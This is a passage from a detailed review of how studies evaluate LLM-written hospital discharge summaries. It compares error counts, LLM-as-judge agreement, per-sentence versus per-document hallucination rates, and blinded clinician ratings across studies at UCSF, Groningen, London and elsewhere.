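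Even then, most of the physicians' facts would have no support in the notes the models received, so it would still be unfair to judge a draft only by its resemblance to the physician's summary. The study gives much weaker evidence about where the extra facts came from. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* sorted such content by origin, into categories that included referral letters, outpatient records, earlier admissions, and the physician's own memory or inference. A hospital could give a model the letters and earlier records, but not what a physician remembers and never wrote down.

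### VeriFact and its clinician labels

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker and tests it on hospital courses, using far more human labels than Dua and colleagues had. The software splits all of a patient's notes into short facts and stores each with its date and type of author. For each statement in the hospital course, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then gives one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the record fully backs the statement, "not supported" covers contradictions and partial support, and "not addressed" means the record does not mention the matter.

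In a published example, a draft summary stated that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man (put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes show that they did it for a procedure. The checker marked the statement "not supported" and explained why. Both the draft and the notes mention the intubation, so a score based on similar wording could easily miss the error.

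The test set contains two hospital course summaries for each of 100 MIMIC-III patients, one written by the physician and one by Llama from the notes. The team split these summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others single claims. The final dataset, released in August 2026, has 13,070. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label served as the reference. Labelling took 25 clinicians a total of 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label, which is why there is interest in automating it.

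On the model-written hospital courses, the checker's best agreement with the clinicians' majority label was 92.7% for sentences and 88.8% for single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that the checker is therefore better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours the checker, because individual mistakes affect a majority label less, which makes it easier to match than one colleague's opinion. A fairer test would compare each clinician with the majority of the others.

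High agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are true. In the example about the 77-year-old man, the checker marked 27 of 30 statements as supported. If those verdicts were right, a program that approved everything would have scored 90%.

The clinicians themselves had trouble identifying unsupported statements. When at least one of the three chose "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. If these figures average agreement over pairs of clinicians, a two-to-one split counts as 33%, so the three were rarely unanimous that a statement lacked support. The human standard is therefore weakest for the statements that matter most in an audit.

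The checker also had difficulty telling the two negative verdicts apart, and tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". One of its best versions never used "not addressed" for a sentence from a model-written hospital course, even though that is the correct verdict for something the model made up. Merging the two verdicts raised agreement on physician-written text by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%.

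The lower figure for physicians' text matters in practice because Chung and colleagues expect the checker to become less accurate as clinicians edit drafts and add information that is not in the notes.

Splitting the text can also introduce errors. One draft listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The software turned this into the claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. The checker also treats the record as true, so an old mistake that clinicians have copied forward can count as support. It can't detect omissions because it only checks claims that appear in the draft.

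### How far to trust a model as judge

Grolleau and colleagues checked for omissions by having a panel of ten language models vote on whether each key fact that physicians had picked to test MedAgentBrief was in the summary. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the panel's agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single physician's agreement was 0.67. The result suggests that a panel can take over the checking once physicians have chosen the key facts, but the test involved only 90 facts and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

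Models do worse on longer lists of questions. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared six models with a clinician on 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer as the clinician 81% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. GPT-5.4 agreed 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Many matches would have occurred by chance because some questions had the same answer for nearly every summary.

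Results also depend on what counts as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found 66% to 96% agreement between LLM judges and experts, with a median of 83%. Structured checks of facts generally did better than open-ended ratings. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

These judges are attractive mainly because they are fast. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini took 22 seconds to rate a clinical summary, while a human expert took ten minutes. Its ratings agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

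Using more judges makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models as judges of whether answers to medical questions showed appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and on the 50 answers compared, taking a majority vote of the models did not improve agreement with the clinicians. Models may miss the same problems, and a vote can't correct for that.

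A judge may also favour its own writing. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this can distort comparisons even when overall agreement with physicians is high. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic preference of this kind in three leading models on diagnostic and treatment cases. It also found that the models disagreed with physicians and with one another, and that none matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks.

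A model judge is therefore useful for pointing clinicians to doubtful statements, or for checking whether a new version of a system makes more unsupported claims than the last. A judge used to compare a model with physicians needs testing against several clinicians on the same kind of text. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing the judge separately on each criterion, because it may be reliable on one and unreliable on another.

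### A study in which a model did all the scoring

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and clinician-written discharge summaries for 401 newborns in an intensive care unit in India. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, wrote one set and scored both against the record. Clinicians helped design and validate the list of 72 items to score, such as the duration of antibiotic treatment, but did not score any summaries. The model's summaries scored 0.91 out of 1 for completeness and 0.95 for avoiding hallucination, compared with 0.67 and 0.78 for the clinicians' summaries.

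The design favours the model. The same model wrote summaries and judged them, so any preference for its own phrasing would raise its scores. The team also revised the writing prompts over 15 rounds, based on omissions the evaluation had found, which tuned the software to this judge. The clinicians had written their summaries during ordinary care, without the list.

The list explains much of the gap in completeness. Of the 2,703 omissions in the clinicians' summaries, about half concerned vital signs (1,032), such as a missing blood pressure range, or procedures (342). The difference was much smaller for medications, where an omission is more likely to matter to the next doctor. Clinicians made 489 medication omissions and the model made 409.

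The paper is also inconsistent on hallucination. The model does better in the results section but has the lower score in the discussion, 0.692 against 0.738. The paper attributes that lower score to inferences from sparse notes. Clinicians' scores for even a small sample of the summaries would have helped show which figures are correct.

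## Error counts by physicians who read the whole record

Few teams have had physicians read the whole record of real hospital stays and count the errors in each summary, because the work is slow. The most detailed comparison of a model with physicians is the UCSF study by Williams and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025.

### How the UCSF reviewers counted errors

The team randomly selected 100 hospital medicine stays from 2019 to 2022. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the physicians had written their narratives without a model's help. These narratives ran from the admission diagnosis to the physical examination, including the history of the illness and the hospital course. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote another version from the other notes. The team had developed the prompt on a separate set of 100 stays.

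Twenty-two physicians rated the narratives without knowing who or what had written them, but only the 14 hospitalists among them counted errors. For each stay, two hospitalists independently checked both narratives against the notes, so the model's narrative was not penalized for differing from the physician's. A third reviewer then merged the two lists of errors and, where both hospitalists had found the same error, averaged their harm scores.

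The reviewers first trained on two hospital stays to sort errors into types, and eight did poorly enough to need retraining. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because the physicians' narratives contained more abbreviations and redacted details than the model's. If some reviewers recognised the model's drafts and read them more strictly, the study would exaggerate the difference.

### More omissions, but no more hallucinations

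| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm score per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average harm score per narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors scored 4 or more, in 100 narratives | 6 | 5 |

The model made 1.09 more errors per narrative than the physicians, and omissions account for 0.89 of that difference. The difference in hallucinations is small enough to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues link the omissions to the drafts' brevity. They suggest prompting the model for more detail, which would make the drafts longer.

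The number of errors in the model's drafts varied widely. The standard deviation was 2.54, almost as large as the mean, so some drafts had many errors and others few or none. A clinician who has just signed several clean drafts therefore can't assume that the next one will be clean.

Of the model's six most serious errors, five were omissions and one was an inaccuracy. Eleven serious errors across both groups are too few to show whether the model makes them more often than physicians do. Still, at these rates, a hospital discharging 10,000 patients a year would have about 600 such errors in unedited model drafts, or about 500 if physicians wrote the narratives.

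### Equal harm per error, greater harm per narrative

Errors by the model and by physicians were equally harmful on average, but reviewers gave the model's narratives more than twice the overall harm score of the physicians' narratives. These results are compatible because the average per error does not reflect the number of errors and excludes narratives without any.

Suppose four of ten physicians' narratives and eight of ten drafts contain one error each, and every error scores 1. The average score per error is 1 for both groups, but the average per narrative, counting those without errors as 0, is 0.4 for the physicians' narratives and 0.8 for the drafts.

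In the UCSF study, the model's 100 drafts contained 291 errors and the physicians' 100 narratives contained 182. Multiplying the errors per narrative by the average score per error gives about 3.9 points for the model and 2.4 for physicians, so the model's figure is 61% higher. The reviewers' overall scores differed by more than 61%. Williams and colleagues suggest that several errors in one text have a cumulative effect.

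They also describe the potential for harm as low in both groups, because both averages are below 1, the score for passing distress or inconvenience. But the overall scores seem to understate the rare, serious cases. Only one draft and none of the physicians' narratives scored 4 or more overall, but 11 individual errors did. A narrative with an error that could cause permanent harm should score at least as high as that error.

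This is probably because the narrative scores were averaged across the two physicians and the error scores were not. If one hospitalist notices that a draft leaves out the apixaban restart and scores both the error and the narrative 4, while the other misses it and scores the narrative 0, the error's score stays at 4 but the narrative's average is 2. If so, one of the two physicians often overlooked a serious error despite having read all the notes, and clinicians who have only a few minutes to check a draft may be even more likely to miss one.

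### The stays that UCSF left out

The hospital medicine service had 25,575 adult stays with notes in the years the team studied. The limit of three to six days removed 14,162 of them, and the 31,000-token limit removed over 40% of the rest. The team also left out patients who died or moved between services, and chose its 100 stays from the remaining group, about a quarter of the total.

The missing stays include many of the hardest to summarise, such as a three-week stay in which the patient moves from intensive care to surgery to a general ward. Both the model and the physicians would probably make more errors on such records, but it is unclear whose errors would increase more.

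### Why physicians appear to hallucinate

Reviewers have to count a true statement as a hallucination if it isn't in the notes they review, and the UCSF notes excluded those about the discharge itself. Facts missing from every note raise the same problem, and Dua and colleagues list conversations with patients as a possible source of such facts. In the apixaban case, the physician might have told the patient to call if his stools turned black and recorded that advice only in the summary.

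GPT-4 Turbo had only the notes, so its unsupported statements are more likely than the physicians' to be inventions. The similar counts, 0.23 and 0.31, therefore don't show that physicians make things up as often as the model did. However, Williams and colleagues can't rule out that some physicians misremembered the stay.

The missing notes also favour the model in the count of omissions, because a last-day decision that isn't in the model's source notes can't count as an omission. The count may therefore understate how complete the physicians' narratives were for the family doctor, relative to the drafts.

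### Why the emergency department rates differ

Several of the same researchers had already tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to UCSF's emergency department by patients who were sent home. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, 42% had a hallucination, 47% had an omission and 10% had an inaccuracy. Only 10% of the older GPT-3.5's summaries had no errors.

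These percentages count summaries with at least one error, while the inpatient study counted errors per narrative. The emergency department paper also lists the errors by type, and adding them up puts the two studies on the same scale:

| Errors per summary | Emergency department, GPT-4 | Inpatient stays, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.48 | 0.23 |
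| All errors | 1.22 | 2.91 |

Omissions and inaccuracies were less frequent because GPT-4 summarised a single note of about 800 words for each visit. It had much less to select from and no conflicting entries by different authors to reconcile.

The higher rate of hallucinations has two main causes. In 15 of the 48 cases, GPT-4 filled in information the hospital had redacted to protect the patient's identity. Most of the others concerned what should happen after the visit, which the inpatient narratives didn't cover. GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up in 11 cases and advice about when to return in seven, despite instructions in the prompt not to add information.

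The share of summaries without errors rises from 33% to 47% if filled-in redactions and invented advice are not counted as errors. Excluding the filled-in redactions is fair because a hospital's working notes don't have these gaps. One gap led to the most harmful error in the study, which scored 6, when GPT-4 replaced a redacted diagnosis of migraine with vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The invented advice was often medically suitable, but the model could also produce it in live use. Invented appointments are worse because a family doctor who reads that a patient will see a rheumatologist may not make the referral.

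The teams also settled disagreements differently. In the emergency department study, two residents had to agree on each error or ask a senior physician. The inpatient team merged both reviewers' lists, which tends to give a higher count. Subramanian and Rosner, who worked on the inpatient study, say there is no standard way to evaluate such summaries, so each health system has to develop its own.

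The emergency department study had no physician-written summaries for comparison. Its average harm score of 0.57 per error is lower than the inpatient average of 1.35, but the lower score comes from one physician's ratings of a different kind of document.

### Why rates per sentence mislead

Some developers report errors as a share of sentences, which makes them look rare. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. They all worked for Tortus, a company whose software writes consultation notes, and they used its review platform, CREOLA. Doctors checked 450 notes, most written by GPT-4, against transcripts of mock primary care consultations.

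A clinician signs a whole document, so the important question is how many documents contain an error. If each sentence has the same chance p of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0147 and n = 30, this is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or 36%. The share rises quickly with length:

| Sentences in the document | Documents with at least one hallucination |
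|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 36% |
| 60 | 59% |
| 100 | 77% |

The CREOLA notes averaged 29 sentences and contained 191 hallucinations, or 0.42 per note, nearly twice GPT-4 Turbo's rate at UCSF. The tasks and definitions differ, but a reader who saw only CREOLA's per-sentence rate of 1.47% would probably have guessed that its notes contained fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 Turbo's summaries.

Real errors cluster rather than occurring independently. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 notes each. One set-up, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best set-ups produced only three, so at most 12% of its notes contained a hallucination. The overall rate of 1.47% does not match the rate in either set-up. Because of this clustering, fewer notes contain an error than the formula predicts, but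 the affected notes contain more errors each.

The best set-up's low error rate may not hold for new patients, because the team revised its prompts using largely the same consultations it tested them on.

Per-sentence rates understate omissions even more than hallucinations because the denominator is larger. Asgari and colleagues report that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript's sentences, but a transcript averaged 110 sentences, many of which don't belong in a medical note. Notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, nine times the number of hallucinations, although the omission percentage was little more than twice the hallucination percentage.

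The effect is stronger for hospital records, which averaged about 580 sentences in *OmitEHR*. If a draft left out two important facts that each appeared once in a record of that length, the omission rate would be 0.3%.

The reviewers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error in their data, but omissions were more common, and the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. At UCSF, the model's omissions were more harmful on average than its hallucinations (1.65 against 1.00).

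Clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model's, the same pattern as in the UCSF study.

### Error counts for newer models

No error counts of this kind appear to have been published for hospital courses written by the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent comparison of models with physicians used a different document, the record of a senior physician's first ward round. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two models from late 2025 write this record for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. Three senior emergency physicians, who did not know the source of each record, counted the same three types of error as the UCSF team.

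| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors per record | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Records scored 4 or more for harm | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The models in Hubei made 1.7 to 1.9 times as many errors as the physicians, compared with 1.6 times for GPT-4 Turbo at UCSF, and omissions made up most of the difference in both studies. The tasks differ too much to tell whether newer models have improved. The models in Hubei read only two earlier notes but also had to propose a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a prognosis. One of GPT-5.1's errors was to order too low a level of nursing care for a critically ill patient, which is more a mistake of judgement than of summarising.

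The physicians' errors included copying mistakes, such as writing "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart) instead of "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). One record listed blood pressure drugs that the patient never received.

The paper's conclusions about harm are unreliable because its significance tests don't match its figures. It reports no significant difference in average harm between the models (0.71 and 0.82) and the physicians (0.45), but a standard test on the published means and standard deviations finds a clear difference. It also reports a significant difference in the number of high-harm records (P = 0.02), but the counts of five, eight and two give a P value of about 0.16, which is compatible with chance.

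The newest error count for hospital courses covers only omissions. *OmitEHR* describes software that learned from 5,000 admissions which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to include in a hospital course. For a new draft, the software picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include. A language model checks whether the draft covers them, and the software lists any missing ones as possible omissions.

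The Stanford team tested this on 25 hospital course summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Two physicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each summary. At least one physician confirmed an average of 5.64 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, and both confirmed an average of 2.84. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

These numbers are well above UCSF's 1.75, but that doesn't mean Gemini 2.5 Pro omits more than GPT-4 Turbo did. The UCSF reviewers had to notice omissions unaided, while the Stanford physicians judged a list of suggested omissions, each with a short explanation. The list contained no decoys, such as facts the draft did include, so it's unknown how readily the physicians would have accepted a false suggestion. Two suggestions could also describe the same missing fact. But the physicians saw only ten suggestions per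 draft, so the list may have left out some omissions.

The physicians agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed, which shows how much the count depends on personal judgement. The team also didn't run the software on the hospital courses that clinicians wrote for the same patients, which might have had a similar number of omissions.

Physicians using newer tools also reported more omissions than hallucinations. In Stanford's live pilot of MedAgentBrief, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%), according to the medical reference service epocrates. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on chart summaries. The physicians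 reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate", an error that could lead a physician towards the wrong treatment. The physicians probably missed some omissions because they were commenting on the summaries, not auditing each one against the full chart.

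## Blinded ratings and sign-off decisions

Most comparisons of models with clinicians use blinded reviewers' judgements instead of error counts. The reviewers rate each summary, usually from 1 to 5, or decide whether they would sign it. Their judgements can capture things an error count misses, such as whether the text is easy to follow. But a reviewer who hasn't read the notes can't tell whether a fluent sentence is true, and a model may beat clinicians only because the clinicians' summaries were poor.

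### The claim that models outperform experts

In *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization*, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) compared models with experts on four shorter tasks: summarising radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. The models' summaries were as good as the experts' or better. None of these tasks requires a model to combine dozens of notes from one hospital stay, so the result is weak evidence of how well models summarise a hospital course.

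Aali and colleagues, including Van Veen, ran a similar comparison on hospital courses from MIMIC-IV-BHC. For each of 30 stays, five clinicians read the input and three hospital courses in random order. The patient's physician wrote one, the fine-tuned Llama2-13B wrote another, and GPT-4 wrote the third after being given one worked example. The clinicians rated each course from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency.

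GPT-4 did significantly better than both the physicians and Llama2-13B on all four criteria. All of its marks were 3 or higher, compared with 47% of Llama2-13B's and 40% of the physicians'. The automatic scores had ranked Llama2-13B above GPT-4.

Clinicians gave most of the physicians' hospital courses marks of 1 or 2, an odd result that the study design probably explains much of. The readers judged each hospital course against the input, which was the rest of the same discharge summary. Physicians had little reason to repeat the diagnosis or the medication list in the hospital course, because both appear elsewhere in the document, but a reader looking for "important information" from the input could still lower the mark for leaving them out. If a physician mentioned an event that appeared nowhere else in the discharge summary, the reader could not confirm it and might have treated it as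 a mistake.

Removing names and dates may also have lowered the ratings of the physicians' summaries. In the published extract about the torn spleen, the physician's text begins "Ms was admitted to on", with gaps where the identifiers had been. Such gaps make a text less fluent and suggest to the reader that a person wrote it.

The readers were three radiologists, one internist and one nurse. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unusual group, since radiologists are not the main readers of discharge summaries. All five appear to be co-authors of the paper. The records averaged only about 700 tokens. The study is good evidence that these readers liked how GPT-4 condensed a short, nearly finished discharge summary, but weak evidence that GPT-4 could outperform physicians at writing a hospital course from the notes.

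### Equal overall marks for shorter drafts

In the UCSF study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers had a harder task and could check the narratives against the notes. Besides counting errors, the hospitalists, family doctors and nursing-facility physicians rated the overall quality of the same 100 pairs of narratives. GPT-4 Turbo's drafts averaged 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' narratives 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers had no clear preference between the two.

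Reviewers rated the drafts more concise than the physicians' narratives (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). The difference in concision was largest among the physicians who receive discharge summaries. Family doctors gave the drafts 3.51 for concision and the narratives 3.07, and nursing-facility physicians gave them 4.18 and 3.62. Every group of reviewers rated the drafts less comprehensive.

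Hospitalists found 60% more errors in these same drafts than in the physicians' narratives. Overall ratings can therefore be equal even when error counts differ, probably because reviewers reward clear, brief writing and many of the errors were minor.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from the University Medical Centre in Groningen, the Netherlands. The team tested a later version of Epic's tool, which used GPT-4o and wrote in Dutch. Epic supplied the prompt, and the hospital could change neither it nor the model. The team hid any existing hospital course from the tool, so it had to work from the other notes.

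The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in one week of April 2025, and 300 of them had a finished letter by a physician. The team excluded eight of these, six because the tool failed to produce a draft, which left 292 pairs of physician letters and tool drafts from 16 departments. Two clinicians from a pool of eight marked both texts in each pair. They also answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

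| | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Both reviewers trusted it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| One reviewer trusted it | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Neither reviewer trusted it | 3.1% | 0% |

The totals are equal because the drafts gained about as much for conciseness as they lost for completeness. But a shorter text doesn't make up for a missing treatment plan for the next clinician. The trust question avoids this problem because reviewers had to weigh the faults themselves. They answered "no" 52 times for the drafts and 13 times for the physicians' summaries, out of 584 answers for each.

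The tool's drafts were also similar in length for every patient. They averaged 124 words and none was longer than 176, while the physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966. Drafts of similar length will leave out much more of a complicated illness than of a simple operation. Twenty drafts (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked parts of the clinical course, and nine lacked parts of the management plan.

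The study's main weakness is that the reviewers did not have the patients' records. If a draft in the apixaban case wrongly gave day 1 as the date the team stopped the drug, it would read as well as a correct one. A reviewer who saw day 3 in the physician's version would notice the conflict but could not tell which date was right. An omitted restart of the drug would be easier to spot, because the physician's version would include it. This may be why the two groups differed in completeness but not in correctness.

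For the same reason, the reviewers' report of no hallucinations isn't very reassuring. Without the notes, they could have recognised only implausible ones. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read these summaries without the full record, so the study is a reasonable test of how the drafts come across to their readers. But a family doctor is worse off trusting a wrong statement than doubting it.

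The sample may also lean towards simpler stays, since physicians may well finish the easy letters first. Fewer than a third of the week's patients had a finished letter, and the team could not compare these patients with the rest.

The blinding was also imperfect. Mehri and colleagues note that clinicians may recognise a model's style, and in their group's earlier work clinicians usually could. In Groningen, every text longer than 176 words came from a physician, so length may have helped reviewers identify the source. Some reviewers may have distrusted the model's drafts because they recognised them, but the drafts' lower completeness marks suggest that much of the distrust came from real faults.

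Another comparison of GPT-4o with human authors, limited to internal medicine, was more favourable to the model. Faculty physicians rated its discharge summaries significantly higher than the human-written ones for quality and readability, and about the same for factuality and completeness. As at UCSF, the model's clearest advantage was in how its text reads.

### How much reviewers agree

Ratings are only useful if another reviewer would give similar ones. Aali and colleagues report an agreement of 0.47 among their five readers, and Mehri and colleagues report 0.87 for the total scores of the drafts. The Groningen reviewers seem to have agreed far more, but the two teams used different measures. Like Cohen's kappa, both correct for the agreement one would expect by chance:

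agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Aali's team used Krippendorff's alpha and Mehri's team used Gwet's AC2, which differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. The trust answers from Groningen can illustrate the effect. Both reviewers trusted 249 drafts, only one trusted 34 and neither trusted 9, so they agreed on 258 of 292 drafts, or 88.4%.

Overall, 91.1% of the answers about drafts were "yes" and 8.9% were "no". Krippendorff's alpha asks how often two reviewers would agree if they answered at random in these proportions:

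expected = 0.911² + 0.089² = 0.838

agreement = (0.884 − 0.838) / (1 − 0.838) = 0.28

Gwet's measure assumes that reviewers guess only on difficult cases, which must be rare if nearly everyone gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives a much lower expected agreement:

expected = 2 × 0.911 × 0.089 = 0.162

agreement = (0.884 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.162) = 0.86

The same answers therefore count as poor agreement on one measure and excellent on the other. The contrast is even greater for the physicians' summaries, where alpha is −0.02 and Gwet's measure is 0.95. Both calculations are correct. Alpha penalizes disagreement heavily when almost all answers are the same, which is why Mehri and colleagues chose Gwet's measure. But that measure can be high even if reviewers never agree on which summaries are bad. For scores from 1 to 5, Gwet's AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses,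 which raises the figure further.

Counting the distrusted drafts is simpler and more useful to a hospital. At least one of the two Groningen reviewers distrusted 43 drafts, but both distrusted only nine. Whether the other 34 passed would have depended on who read them. On average, a reviewer working alone would have rejected 26 of the 43. In live use, the clinician who signs a draft is often its only reader.

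The reviewers disagreed most about the drafts' completeness, with agreement of 0.74 on Gwet's measure, compared with 0.93 for correctness. Physicians in the *OmitEHR* test also had difficulty agreeing on completeness. The high agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every text received close to full marks and the reviewers could not check the facts.

### Whether a doctor would sign the draft

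A hospital can't tell from a mark of 4 out of 5 whether a summary is good enough to use. Two studies at Imperial College Healthcare in London asked more directly, by having doctors say whether they would sign each summary. The studies are easy to confuse, and Imperial's web page about the larger one lists the smaller one's journal instead.

In the smaller study, Goldsmith and residents developed a prompt template for GPT-4. In the first round, the residents refused to sign 20 of 43 drafts (47%). After the team revised the prompt and the input, the residents refused 7 of 39 (18%). But the share they would sign unchanged barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The second form had a new option, "yes, with minor changes", which the residents chose for 28% of the drafts. Much of the apparent improvement may come from the form, since residents in the first round had to either accept or refuse a draft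 that needed one small correction.

On nine held-out test cases, the residents would have signed three drafts unchanged and five with minor changes, and they refused one. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be from 2% to 43%. The residents had helped write the prompt, had cared for the patients and knew that a model had written every draft. There were no clinicians' summaries for comparison. The study did include some patients with long stays, and the average stay across its 52 cases was 15 days.

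The larger study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., *JAMA Network Open*, November 2026), is far more informative. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on records from five London hospitals, and covered 1,294 hospital stays, according to Imperial College London. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries read the model's draft for about half of the stays and the summary a clinician had written at the time for the rest. They did not know which texts came from the model.

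Raters judged 92% of the drafts fit to sign with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. The drafts also did better on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported the results under a more cautious headline, *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* (2026), which means "AI writes discharge reports that are better in some respects".

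Yusuf Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026) that the reviewers compared the texts with the full electronic records. The team had decided in advance how far the drafts could fall short of the clinicians' summaries and still count as no worse. The drafts easily met this standard, with an approval rate 22.2 percentage points higher than that of the clinicians' summaries.

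Reviewers also scored the harm that missing or wrong information could cause. In the clinical summary section, 26.2% of the drafts scored 3 or more, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' texts. The gap was wider in the section on plans and requested actions (26.8% compared with 51.5%).

Reviewers would have required more than minor changes before signing 30% of the clinicians' summaries, although hospitals had already used these documents. Reviewers may be stricter with a stranger's text than with their own, and they were judging stays from 2022 and 2023 without the pressure of working on a ward. Even so, the figure suggests that the existing summaries are a low standard for comparison.

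Reviewers gave 26.2% of the drafts a high harm score for the clinical summary but rejected only about 8%, so at least 18% of the drafts must have had a high harm score and still been approved with minor changes or none. For the clinicians' summaries, the minimum is 15%.

These judgements aren't necessarily contradictory. Adding a sentence about restarting apixaban is a minor edit, but the patient could have a stroke if nobody makes it. The 92% therefore measures how little editing the drafts seemed to need, on the assumption that the clinician will notice what is missing. It doesn't show how many drafts would be safe to send out unedited.

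### Why London and San Francisco disagree on harm

Reviewers in London gave high harm scores to fewer of the model's drafts than of the clinicians' summaries. At UCSF, reviewers judged the model's narratives more harmful overall than the clinicians'. The London study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the GPT-4 Turbo used at UCSF, so a better model can't explain its more favorable result. The studies also differed in several other ways.

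| | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | Clinicians at five hospitals | Physicians on one hospital medicine service |
| Stays compared | 645 for the model, 649 others for clinicians | The same 100 for both |
| Length of stay | Median of 3 days | 3 to 6 days |
| Reviewers scoring harm | 12 doctors | 14 hospitalists, two per stay |
| Measure of harm | Share scoring 3 or more | Average from 0 to 7 |
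| Model | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| Clinicians | 45.1% | 0.36 |

The London harm scores were much higher than UCSF's for both kinds of text. The averages and standard deviations at UCSF imply that at most 17% of the drafts and 7% of the physicians' narratives there scored 3 or more, where a 3 means potential for temporary injury. Yesil gives the cut-off used in London but doesn't describe the scale. If it was the same as UCSF's, nearly half of the London clinicians' summaries could have injured a patient. It seems more likely that the scale was different or that the London reviewers scored more severely.

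A harsher scale would raise the scores on both sides, so it can't explain why the order reversed. The choice between an average and a cut-off matters more. An average rises with every small error, and the UCSF drafts had many of those. Both sides had almost the same number of serious errors at UCSF, and a cut-off counts only the more serious cases. On serious harm, then, the UCSF study found little difference, while the other study found an advantage for the model.

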